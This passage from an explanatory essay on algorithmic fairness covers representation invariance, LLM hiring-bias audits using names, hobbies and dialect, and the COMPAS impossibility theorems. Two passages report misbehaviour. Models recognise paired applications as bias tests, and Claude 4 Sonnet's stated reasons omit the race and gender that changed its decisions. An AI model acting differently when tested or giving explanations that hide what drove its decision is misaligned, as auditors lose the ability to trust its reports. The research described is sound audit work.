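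The bound constrains an ordinary model less, because such a model already makes many mistakes. The lender that relies on the district is wrong about 140 people in group A and 260 in group B, so its error rates are 28% and 52%, which add up to 80 points. Hiding the group from this lender means hiding the district, and it would then approve everyone. Its error rates would be 24% and 36%, which add up to 60 points. Demographic parity would therefore reduce errors here, but it would also eliminate the lender's profit.

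The bound also depends on the labels being accurate. If the South branch's strict record-keeping explains the whole difference in recorded repayment, the true base rates are equal and the lower bound on errors measured against actual repayment is zero.

### What happened when researchers enforced invariance

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two diagnostic tasks using chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. They used fair normalizing flows, which transform the data so that the groups' representations have nearly the same distribution. They could apply this method to everyone at once or separately to people with each outcome.

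To study large differences in base rates, the researchers removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. In the Dutch census data, for instance, the models predicted whether someone had a high-level occupation, so the researchers deleted half of the women who had one. This left training base rates of 20% for women and 62% for men. The table gives the results on similarly altered test data, averaged over three training runs. Each cell lists the results for ordinary training, overall invariance and invariance within outcomes, in that order.

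| Prediction (groups compared) | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | AUC for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, US census (sex) | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 |
| High-level occupation, Dutch census (sex) | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 |
| High violent crime, US communities (share of Black residents) | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 |
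| Credit default, Taiwan (sex) | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS (race) | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 |
| Fluid in the lungs, X-ray (sex) | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Enlarged heart, X-ray (sex) | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 |

Overall invariance nearly closed the parity gap everywhere, but on the Dutch data the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The equalized-odds gap also grew in three of the other tables. It shrank for COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, where ordinary training had left room for improvement, but invariance within outcomes reduced it further. Invariance within outcomes lost little accuracy anywhere and failed to narrow the equalized-odds gap only in the communities data, where one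 of the subgroups it had to align contained fewer than 80 records.

These gaps depend on the threshold. The table uses the threshold that best separated positive from negative cases in the validation data. When the researchers used a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the five tabular datasets, overall invariance widened the equalized-odds gap only on the Dutch data, from 0.06 to 0.22. They point out that at this threshold the model predicted very few positive cases in any group on several of the other datasets, which makes any gap look small. The Dutch result is therefore the most reliable evidence that erasure can create a new disparity.

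Overall invariance also worked less well when base rates changed. The team trained models on Dutch data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. The parity gap under overall invariance grew from 0.02 to 0.19, because the mix of outcomes in each group had changed. With invariance within outcomes, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, at 0.05 before and 0.03 after. A hospital whose patients change over time would therefore have reason to prefer invariance within outcomes. But this method can hide real differences between patients with the same diagnosis. If one group's cases are usually more severe, for example, the same representation may stand for a severe case in one group and a mild one in the other.

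None of the methods made the representation completely independent of the group. After the strongest overall erasure, probes still recovered the group with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays. On the Dutch data, the group became slightly easier to recover among people with the same outcome, with the AUC rising from 0.77 to 0.79.

### Why partial removal can help

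Many earlier papers reported that erasure made models fairer. Parikh and colleagues think this probably happened because the methods failed to erase group information. Mild pressure to hide the group may act as regularization, which discourages a model from relying on details it doesn't need. In their adversarial training on X-rays, the equalized-odds gap for fluid in the lungs was only 0.03, but a probe could recover the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.95. The small gap clearly did not come from removing sex from the representation.

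They also compared 51 configurations of many methods on this task, with one training run each. LEACE left sex recoverable with an AUC of 0.96. This is consistent with its guarantee because the researchers also used nonlinear probes. Several methods pushed the probes close to chance, but they usually worsened the diagnosis too. For example, Obliviator, a recent method, lowered the diagnostic AUC from 0.84 to about 0.75.

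Weaker erasure sometimes worked better than strong erasure, as in the results for fluid in the lungs when the researchers increased the strength of overall invariance.

| Strength | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | AUC for the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.839 |
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.835 |
| 0.50 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.835 |
| 0.95 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.830 |

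At medium strength, the equalized-odds gap almost closed with hardly any loss of accuracy, and the results for enlarged hearts were similar. The ordinary model probably contained far more information about sex than it needed. A probe could recover sex from it with an AUC of 0.98. In the test data, 31% of men and 20.5% of women had the condition, so predicting sex from the diagnosis alone would give an AUC of only about 0.55. Parikh and colleagues recommend reducing group information to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair predictions, and see no reason to aim for zero.

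Newer erasure methods may do better. Mogharabin and colleagues propose KINDER, which first transforms the representation so that many nonlinear patterns become linear, and then removes the directions in which the groups' averages differ. They report good results on text, tables and images, but their proof that group information is erased completely assumes that group differences take a particular simple form. Parikh and colleagues did not test KINDER, but they applied LEACE after a similar transformation. Linear probes then performed close to chance, while nonlinear probes still recovered sex with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.91.

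A developer who only wants smaller gaps can still use these methods if the gaps shrink on the developer's own data. On the US income data, though, overall invariance left a larger equalized-odds gap than ordinary training at every erasure strength that Parikh and colleagues tried, including weak ones.

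## Does removing names stop language models from discriminating?

A lender can delete the column that records an applicant's race or sex, but an employer that screens CVs with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, has no such column to delete. An applicant's name usually suggests their sex and often their ethnicity, but a school, a sports club, a list of languages, a career gap or a turn of phrase may do so too. Some employers remove names and contact details, hoping that what remains describes only the applicant's qualifications.

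### How a paired test works

Researchers test whether a name affects a model's decision by giving it the same CV twice and changing only the name. Economists first used this method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

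Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to one candidate at a time, for about 6,000 real job postings. Only pairs that got different answers reveal anything about the name. If b pairs favour the white name and c pairs favour the Black name, out of n pairs in total, the gap is

(b − c) / n.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, favoured the CV with the white name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the CV with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The CVs in each pair were otherwise identical, so the names must have caused the gap.

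A paired test can't detect a disadvantage that comes from something both CVs contain. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year, and 30% of women and 10% of men have one. Swapping the names never changes a decision, so the test detects no bias, yet 90% of men and only 70% of women pass. Like a blind model, a model that ignores names may still have a disparate impact. Names can suggest social class as well as race, so a difference in results between names may not be due to race alone.

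The test also fails if the CVs differ in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made this mistake in one experiment. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to lower a candidate's rating by 0.32 on a five-point scale. They discovered that their schedule had assigned weaker applications to the Black names. Once they compared the same applications, the effect fell to about 0.01.

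Models may also recognise when they are being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names, and later asked an open question about what the request was for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but never did so when asked the same question about a single application. They always ranked the four candidates equally, but they also did this when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular.

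### Whom do names favour now?

Gao and colleagues found that only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly favoured white or male names. All the other models dated from 2024 or later. The table gives some of the gaps, in percentage points.

| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of male names |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of female names |
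| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of female names |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.04 in favour of Black names | Not listed here |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Among the newer models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train out prejudice first overshot and later came closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but their evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model, and they did not examine how any company trained its models.

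Vohra and Ravikiran found even less evidence of discrimination. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of comparisons. Job applications with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on average on a five-point scale, a difference that might be due to chance. When the models ranked four candidates of varying quality, any penalty for Black names in hiring was at most about 0.05 places, compared with an advantage of 0.11 places for being listed first. The experiment used only 12 basic applications in each field, and its ranking tests for loans and patients were too imprecise to rule out small penalties.

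Other recent work has found bias against women and minorities. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements given to six freely downloadable models, including DeepSeek-R1. Women got lower recommendation scores when an advertisement used "agentic" language, which is associated with stereotypically masculine traits. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The main cause of the bias was an explicit label giving the candidate's group, so these results may not apply to CVs where the name is the only clue. They suggest that a model can pass a bias test with one advertisement and fail it with another.

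### When the instructions ask for fairness

An employer might try telling the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this worked, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that those studies' tests were too simple. They varied the names and pronouns on real CVs from information technology workers and tried four anti-discrimination instructions, one of which explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as disfavouring them.

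In a simple test, anti-discrimination instructions kept the racial gap below 2 percentage points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. With the same instructions, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no".

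Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's text included remarks about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained this, but deleting those remarks made little difference. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models' internal state. As in the work on word embeddings, they looked for directions that corresponded to race and gender, using a separate set of invented examples. They then moved every internal state to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction, instead of subtracting everything along it. If male candidates average 3 along the gender direction and female candidates average 1, the edit sets everyone to 2. Subtracting everything would set everyone to 0, which had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models in early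 trials.

The edit reduced every gap to less than 2.5 points, and most to less than 1. Karvonen and Marks measured the models' decisions, not whether a probe could still recover race or sex, so the edit could reduce the gaps without removing every trace of either. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the four edited models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

The edit could also change how strict a model was. In the realistic test, Gemma 3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% afterwards. Correcting bias can't fully explain this 13.5-point rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. With two groups of equal size and a gap of 12 points, raising the lower group to the level of the higher one would add only 6 points to the average. An employer using this method would need to check whether the model still accepted suitable candidates.

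The method also requires access to a model's internal state, so employers can't apply it to a commercial model available only through a website or programming interface. Karvonen and Marks tested it on four open models, with only two racial groups and two genders, and without detailed job descriptions.

### What remains after the name has gone

Karvonen and Marks also tested CVs without names. They added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white university in the same city, such as Georgetown or Emory. The open models still favoured candidates from the Black colleges, by up to 7.6 points. Colleges differ in prestige as well as race, but an edit based on the racial direction greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

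The Singapore study *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary details in a CV could disadvantage minority candidates. The researchers wrote 100 CVs without names for real job advertisements. They then made 40 versions of each, keeping the job qualifications the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different ethnic groups and genders. For instance, a candidate might speak Mandarin and build computers, or speak Tamil and practise Indian dance.

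Language models could infer both attributes from these details. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's F1 scores as the researchers added more details. An F1 score accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, and a perfect score is 1.

| Details on the CV | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
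| Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | 0.98 |

Languages alone raised the score for ethnicity from 0.13 to about 0.97. To hide ethnicity, an employer would therefore have to remove languages, which may be useful information for some jobs.

Tan and colleagues then asked 18 models to compare each version with the same CV without the added details. Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.3 among the eight groups, and Indian candidates ranked lowest. When the models scored each CV separately, Malay women came last. The order was fairly consistent across models, but the differences were modest. In the direct comparisons, the best group's win rate averaged 6.5 percentage points higher than the worst group's.

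Some added details might be relevant to a job, since membership of a robotics club suggests technical interest. But the pattern was similar in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. In a smaller test on four models, the version with the language associated with Chinese candidates won most often even when nothing else differed. The researchers had excluded jobs that required a particular language. They deliberately chose stereotypical details, so their results measure how vulnerable the models are, not how often the models discriminate against real applicants.

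A language model can even introduce clues to gender that the applicant never wrote. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave several models 30 anonymous German job profiles, each paired with 40 different names, and asked them to write CVs. The researchers then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier could still tell whether a CV was written for a man or a woman 82.5% of the time when GPT-4o mini had written it, and 87.7% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had.

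The strongest clue to gender was the word *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini preferred a synonym, and Gemini preferred *Profi*. The classifier did little better than chance at telling German names from Turkish ones. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether a screening program would treat the CVs differently, and they stress that being able to recover an applicant's gender doesn't prove discrimination. Applicants who use a language model to write a CV can reduce the risk by leaving their name out of the request.

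### Dialect

The clearest evidence that bias can occur without names comes from dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Their materials included 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English.

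The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given adjective. For an adjective x, the basic comparison is

log [P(x | African American English text) / P(x | standard English text)].

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the first text and 0.1% after the second, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive. This means the model associates the word more strongly with the dialect, even though the prompt never mentions race.

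In the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly favoured the words "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, its top words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

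The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of those who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English. No court would decide a case this way, but the experiment shows that dialect alone could change the models' judgements.

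GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human ratings of its answers, described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without them, but it described speakers of African American English almost as unfavourably. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the models' adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for African Americans, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for speakers of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers had removed the prejudice they knew to look for and left the rest.

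These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on names and dialect. The table shows how often the models answered "yes" when asked whether someone was hireable, relative to their answers for a white name or standard English.

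| Change to the text | Average change in "hireable" answers | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Black name | 3.1 points more often | 19 of 19 |
| Arab name | 7.6 points more often | 19 of 19 |
| African American English | 30.5 points less often | 19 of 19 |

Sixteen of the models also rated speakers of the dialect as less intelligent. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected name-based hiring decisions because auditors can easily test them, while dialect is harder to notice. The same models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, so even the effect of names depended on the question.

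If both effects operate in the same system, removing names could leave Black applicants worse off, because they would lose a small advantage and keep a larger penalty. This is a guess, since Törnberg measured the effects separately. The dialect experiment also used only 15 pairs of short self-introductions, written to contain many features of the dialect. Most people write CVs in standard English, so the penalty is more likely to matter if an employer uses a model to assess social media posts or written answers to interview questions.

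*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) retested the 2,019 pairs of tweets on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. All three rated the dialect versions less favourably, and the differences grew when the models rated both versions together, by about half on average in DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialect often made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that models described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model may have learned to avoid insulting a racial group but still rate its dialect less favourably.

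Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version of that tweet. This narrowed the gap for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it for others. The training worked less reliably when the model compared tweets side by side.

The training data may explain part of the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major data sets. It also cites evidence that reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training, often give higher scores to standard English.

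### Do larger or reasoning models do better?

Model size has no consistent effect on bias. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear racial gap but favoured women. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B also favoured Black names. Tan and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and bias. Among the older models that Hofmann and colleagues tested, the larger ones were more prejudiced against African American English.

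The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before rating job applications, and the small advantage for Black names almost disappeared. Karvonen and Marks found that brief reasoning removed the bias that Meta's company information had caused, but the bias returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In Tan and colleagues' tests, asking for an explanation slightly increased the average gap between groups.

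An employer also can't rely on a model's explanations to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race and gender. The model never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying her government experience was transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government.

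### From tests to hiring systems

None of these experiments tested a hiring system that an employer was using. They show that particular models can change their decisions because of a name, a hobby or a dialect, but a commercial system may use another model, give it a detailed job description and leave the final choice to a recruiter. Since a few sentences about company culture were enough to create a bias, results from a model tested on its own don't reliably predict how the finished product will behave. An employer would have to test the whole system with its own instructions and job descriptions.

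How much a gap matters also depends on how selective the employer is. If a system passes 80% of one group and 77% of another, the second group has almost the same chance. If it passes 6% and 3%, the gap is still 3 points, but the second group has only half the chance. Most of the experiments did not reproduce the very low acceptance rates of a popular employer.

Even a good paired test of the whole system would miss rules that treat identical CVs alike but exclude more people from one group, as in the career-gap example. To find those rules, an employer has to compare pass rates between groups of real applicants, then check whether the criteria behind any difference are necessary for the job. This matters in the lawsuit against Workday, which sells screening software. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face claims that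 its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The recent name tests mostly found no bias against Black or female candidates, but they can't settle that case because they did not examine Workday's software, its real applicants or the effect of age.

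## Do conflicting fairness measures rule out an unbiased model?

An employer that compares how its software treats different groups must choose which rates to compare. The lender in the loan example passed the test of calibration by group but failed demographic parity and equalized odds. If no model can pass every test, every model may seem biased by some standard. This argument grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending.

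### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions, none about race. Most of them do not affect the risk score, according to the *Official Response to Science Advances* from the developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe). Tim Brennan, a Northpointe founder, told ProPublica that it was hard to leave out everything that correlates with race, such as poverty and joblessness, because accuracy would fall.

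The journalists took scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested the same people again within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more, labeled "flagged" in the table, as a prediction of reoffending. The table's counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
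| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

ProPublica and the defenders of COMPAS described the same records correctly but used different measures of fairness. ProPublica objected to the two error rates, noting that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be flagged. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row shows. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp similarly argued that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it.

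"Reoffending" in these records means a new arrest, so it depends partly on whom the police choose to arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a data-processing error that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the figures in the last row but has little effect on the error rates.

The error rates matter because a flagged defendant can lose their freedom. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants longer sentences. If a flag added 12 months, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of 12 × 0.214 = 2.6 months more than white defendants.

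### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova proved that Northpointe's test and ProPublica's generally cannot both be met. Let p be a group's base rate and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of positive predictions that are correct. In a group of N people, a rule with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR produces N × p × TPR correct positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false ones. The ratio of false to correct positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

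FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

In the loan example, where a positive prediction means approval, this gives the false positive rates in the original table:

- Group A: 0.76/0.24 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.842 = 66.7%
- Group B: 0.64/0.36 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.25 = 11.1%

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, because the false positive rate is then proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. For COMPAS, p/(1 − p) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if PPV and the true positive rate had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91.

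A rule that never makes a false positive avoids this conflict, because in both groups its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero. But if it misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, the unflagged people in the two groups will reoffend at different rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions: calibration by group, equal average scores across the two groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across the two groups for people who don't. They assumed that the scoring rule is given the exact rate of the outcome among people with each combination of features. The features may reveal the group, and the rule may assign scores partly at random. A real model has less information, so it faces at least the same limits.

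The proof takes only a few lines. Let s be the average score of people who have the outcome and t the average score of people who don't, with both the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × s + (1 − p) × t, and therefore p × (1 − s) = (1 − p) × t.

If the base rates differ, this can hold in both groups only if s = 1 and t = 0, which means every prediction is certain and correct. The conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Neither is true in the loan example, where the calibrated scores of people who would repay average 76.8% in group A and 65.0% in group B.

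Both proofs apply to predictions made by people as well as by computers. A judge who estimates risk imperfectly for groups with different base rates faces the same conflict, so the theorems are not a reason to prefer human judgement to a model.

### How large do the gaps have to be?

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. A rule can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Even when neither is true, the theorem allows gaps much smaller than those in COMPAS.

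Suppose a court removed the COMPAS flag from a random 16% of the flagged Black defendants in ProPublica's data and flagged a random 8% of the unflagged white defendants. The expected gaps, in percentage points, would change as follows.

| Gap between Black and white defendants | COMPAS | After random changes |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 21.4 | 8.1 |
| False negative rate | 19.7 | 4.4 |
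| PPV | 3.8 | 7.8 |

Accuracy would fall by a little over 2 points in each group. No court should do this, since it would treat people differently by race and at random. But it proves that all three gaps can be below 10 points even with COMPAS's predictions. A tool with better information could achieve that with fewer mistakes.

In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) suggest making such a compromise explicit. Their method minimises a weighted total of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. The base rates and the quality of the data affect how small the tolerance can be and what happens to the other measures.

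### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Calibration and equal error rates can even hold exactly if the scores are calibrated and the decisions have equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require both, with decisions made by applying a single threshold to everyone's score. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the groups still have different PPVs and different average scores among people with the same outcome.

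Their method relies on the fact that a lender can build calibrated scores from any list of people it wants to approve. It gives each person on the list the average repayment rate of the approved people in their group, and each person it refuses the average rate of the refused people in their group. These scores lead to the intended decisions at a 70% threshold as long as, in each group, the approved people repay at a rate of at least 70% and the refused people at a rate of less than 70%.

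If the lender knows only the district, no list with equal error rates meets this condition. For at least 70% of the approved applicants in group B to repay, the group's true positive rate must be at least 1.31 times its false positive rate. No rule based on district can achieve a ratio above 1.26 in group A, so the two groups' error rates cannot be equal if the lender approves anyone in group B. Refusing everyone would equalise the rates, but 76% of group A would repay if given loans, so their calibrated scores could not all be below 70%.

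A solution is possible with the rent records described earlier, which split South's applicants into 60% with a 90% chance of repaying and 40% with a 15% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 420 of 500 | 405 of 500 |
| Score of everyone approved | 81.4% | 71.1% |
| Score of everyone refused | 47.5% | 33.7% |
| True positive rate | 342 of 380 (90%) | 288 of 320 (90%) |
| False positive rate | 78 of 120 (65%) | 117 of 180 (65%) |

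To achieve this, the lender has to make worse decisions than it could. In group B, it approves 90 people with a 15% chance of repaying and refuses 15 people with a 90% chance. Its expected profit is $52,500, compared with $110,000 if it approved everyone with at least a 70% chance. The scores are calibrated only because they average good and bad risks together, so calibration does not prove that a lender has used its information well.

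Equalising only the true positive rates would cost the lender far less. It could do this by refusing 28 of group A's applicants from North, which would lose it about $2,800 but would not get anyone in group B a loan.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied their full method to the Broward County scores and removed the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender with national survey data, using people's ability to pay rent, mortgages and utility bills as the outcome. In that simulation, the method equalised only the true positive rates of people with and without education beyond secondary school.

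| Model | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, with all features | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated, with equal true positive rates | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate, without sensitive features | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Closing the gap raised the lender's loss by only 3%. Leaving out the sensitive features raised it by 14% and made creditworthy people in both groups less likely to get loans. But the method for closing the gap has to randomise some scores, so two people with identical records can get different scores.

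### Does fairness require all of these measures?

The theorems would show that every imperfect model is unfair only if fairness required satisfying every measure. Some philosophers deny that it does. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that fairness does not require equal false positive rates. One reason to doubt that measure is that adding people to a group can change its false positive rate even if no one else's score changes. Suppose police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black people who would never reoffend, and COMPAS had correctly given all of them low scores. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 44.8% to 805 of 2,795, or 28.8%.

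*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) makes a more general argument with an imaginary game. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and goes to one of two rooms at random. A program reads the label, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, 10 land heads in each room.

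| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The program ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions, so Hedden regards it as perfectly fair. Yet it violates ten of the eleven measures Hedden examines, all except calibration by group, even though the rooms have equal base rates. Equal PPV is one of the ten, so the argument counts against Northpointe's defence as well as ProPublica's accusation.

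People's race affects their lives in ways that a randomly assigned room does not. Hedden acknowledges this difference but answers that a single fair case is enough to prove that a measure is not always necessary. In its summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the reply *People are not coins* accepts this point but argues that it doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today. It adds that the rejected measures might still be necessary for some of those systems.

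The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other answers. In one, Lily Hu doubts that calibration gives a score the same meaning for everyone, because an imperfect score that is calibrated for one pair of groups will be wrong for others. In the loan example, a score of 60% is correct for South residents in both groups A and B, but too low for the ones with good rent records, 90% of whom would repay.

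Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King ask whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, they treat that as initial evidence that the decision-maker does not. COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, but about three for every four among white defendants. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably burdening others. Their test doesn't require equal rates across groups, so a developer can meet it even when base rates differ.

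Hedden's example is a convincing counterexample to the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair. It doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, since Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of some other unfairness, such as reliance on proxies, and that calibration is probably not enough to make a model fair.

### Changing the decision or the conditions behind it

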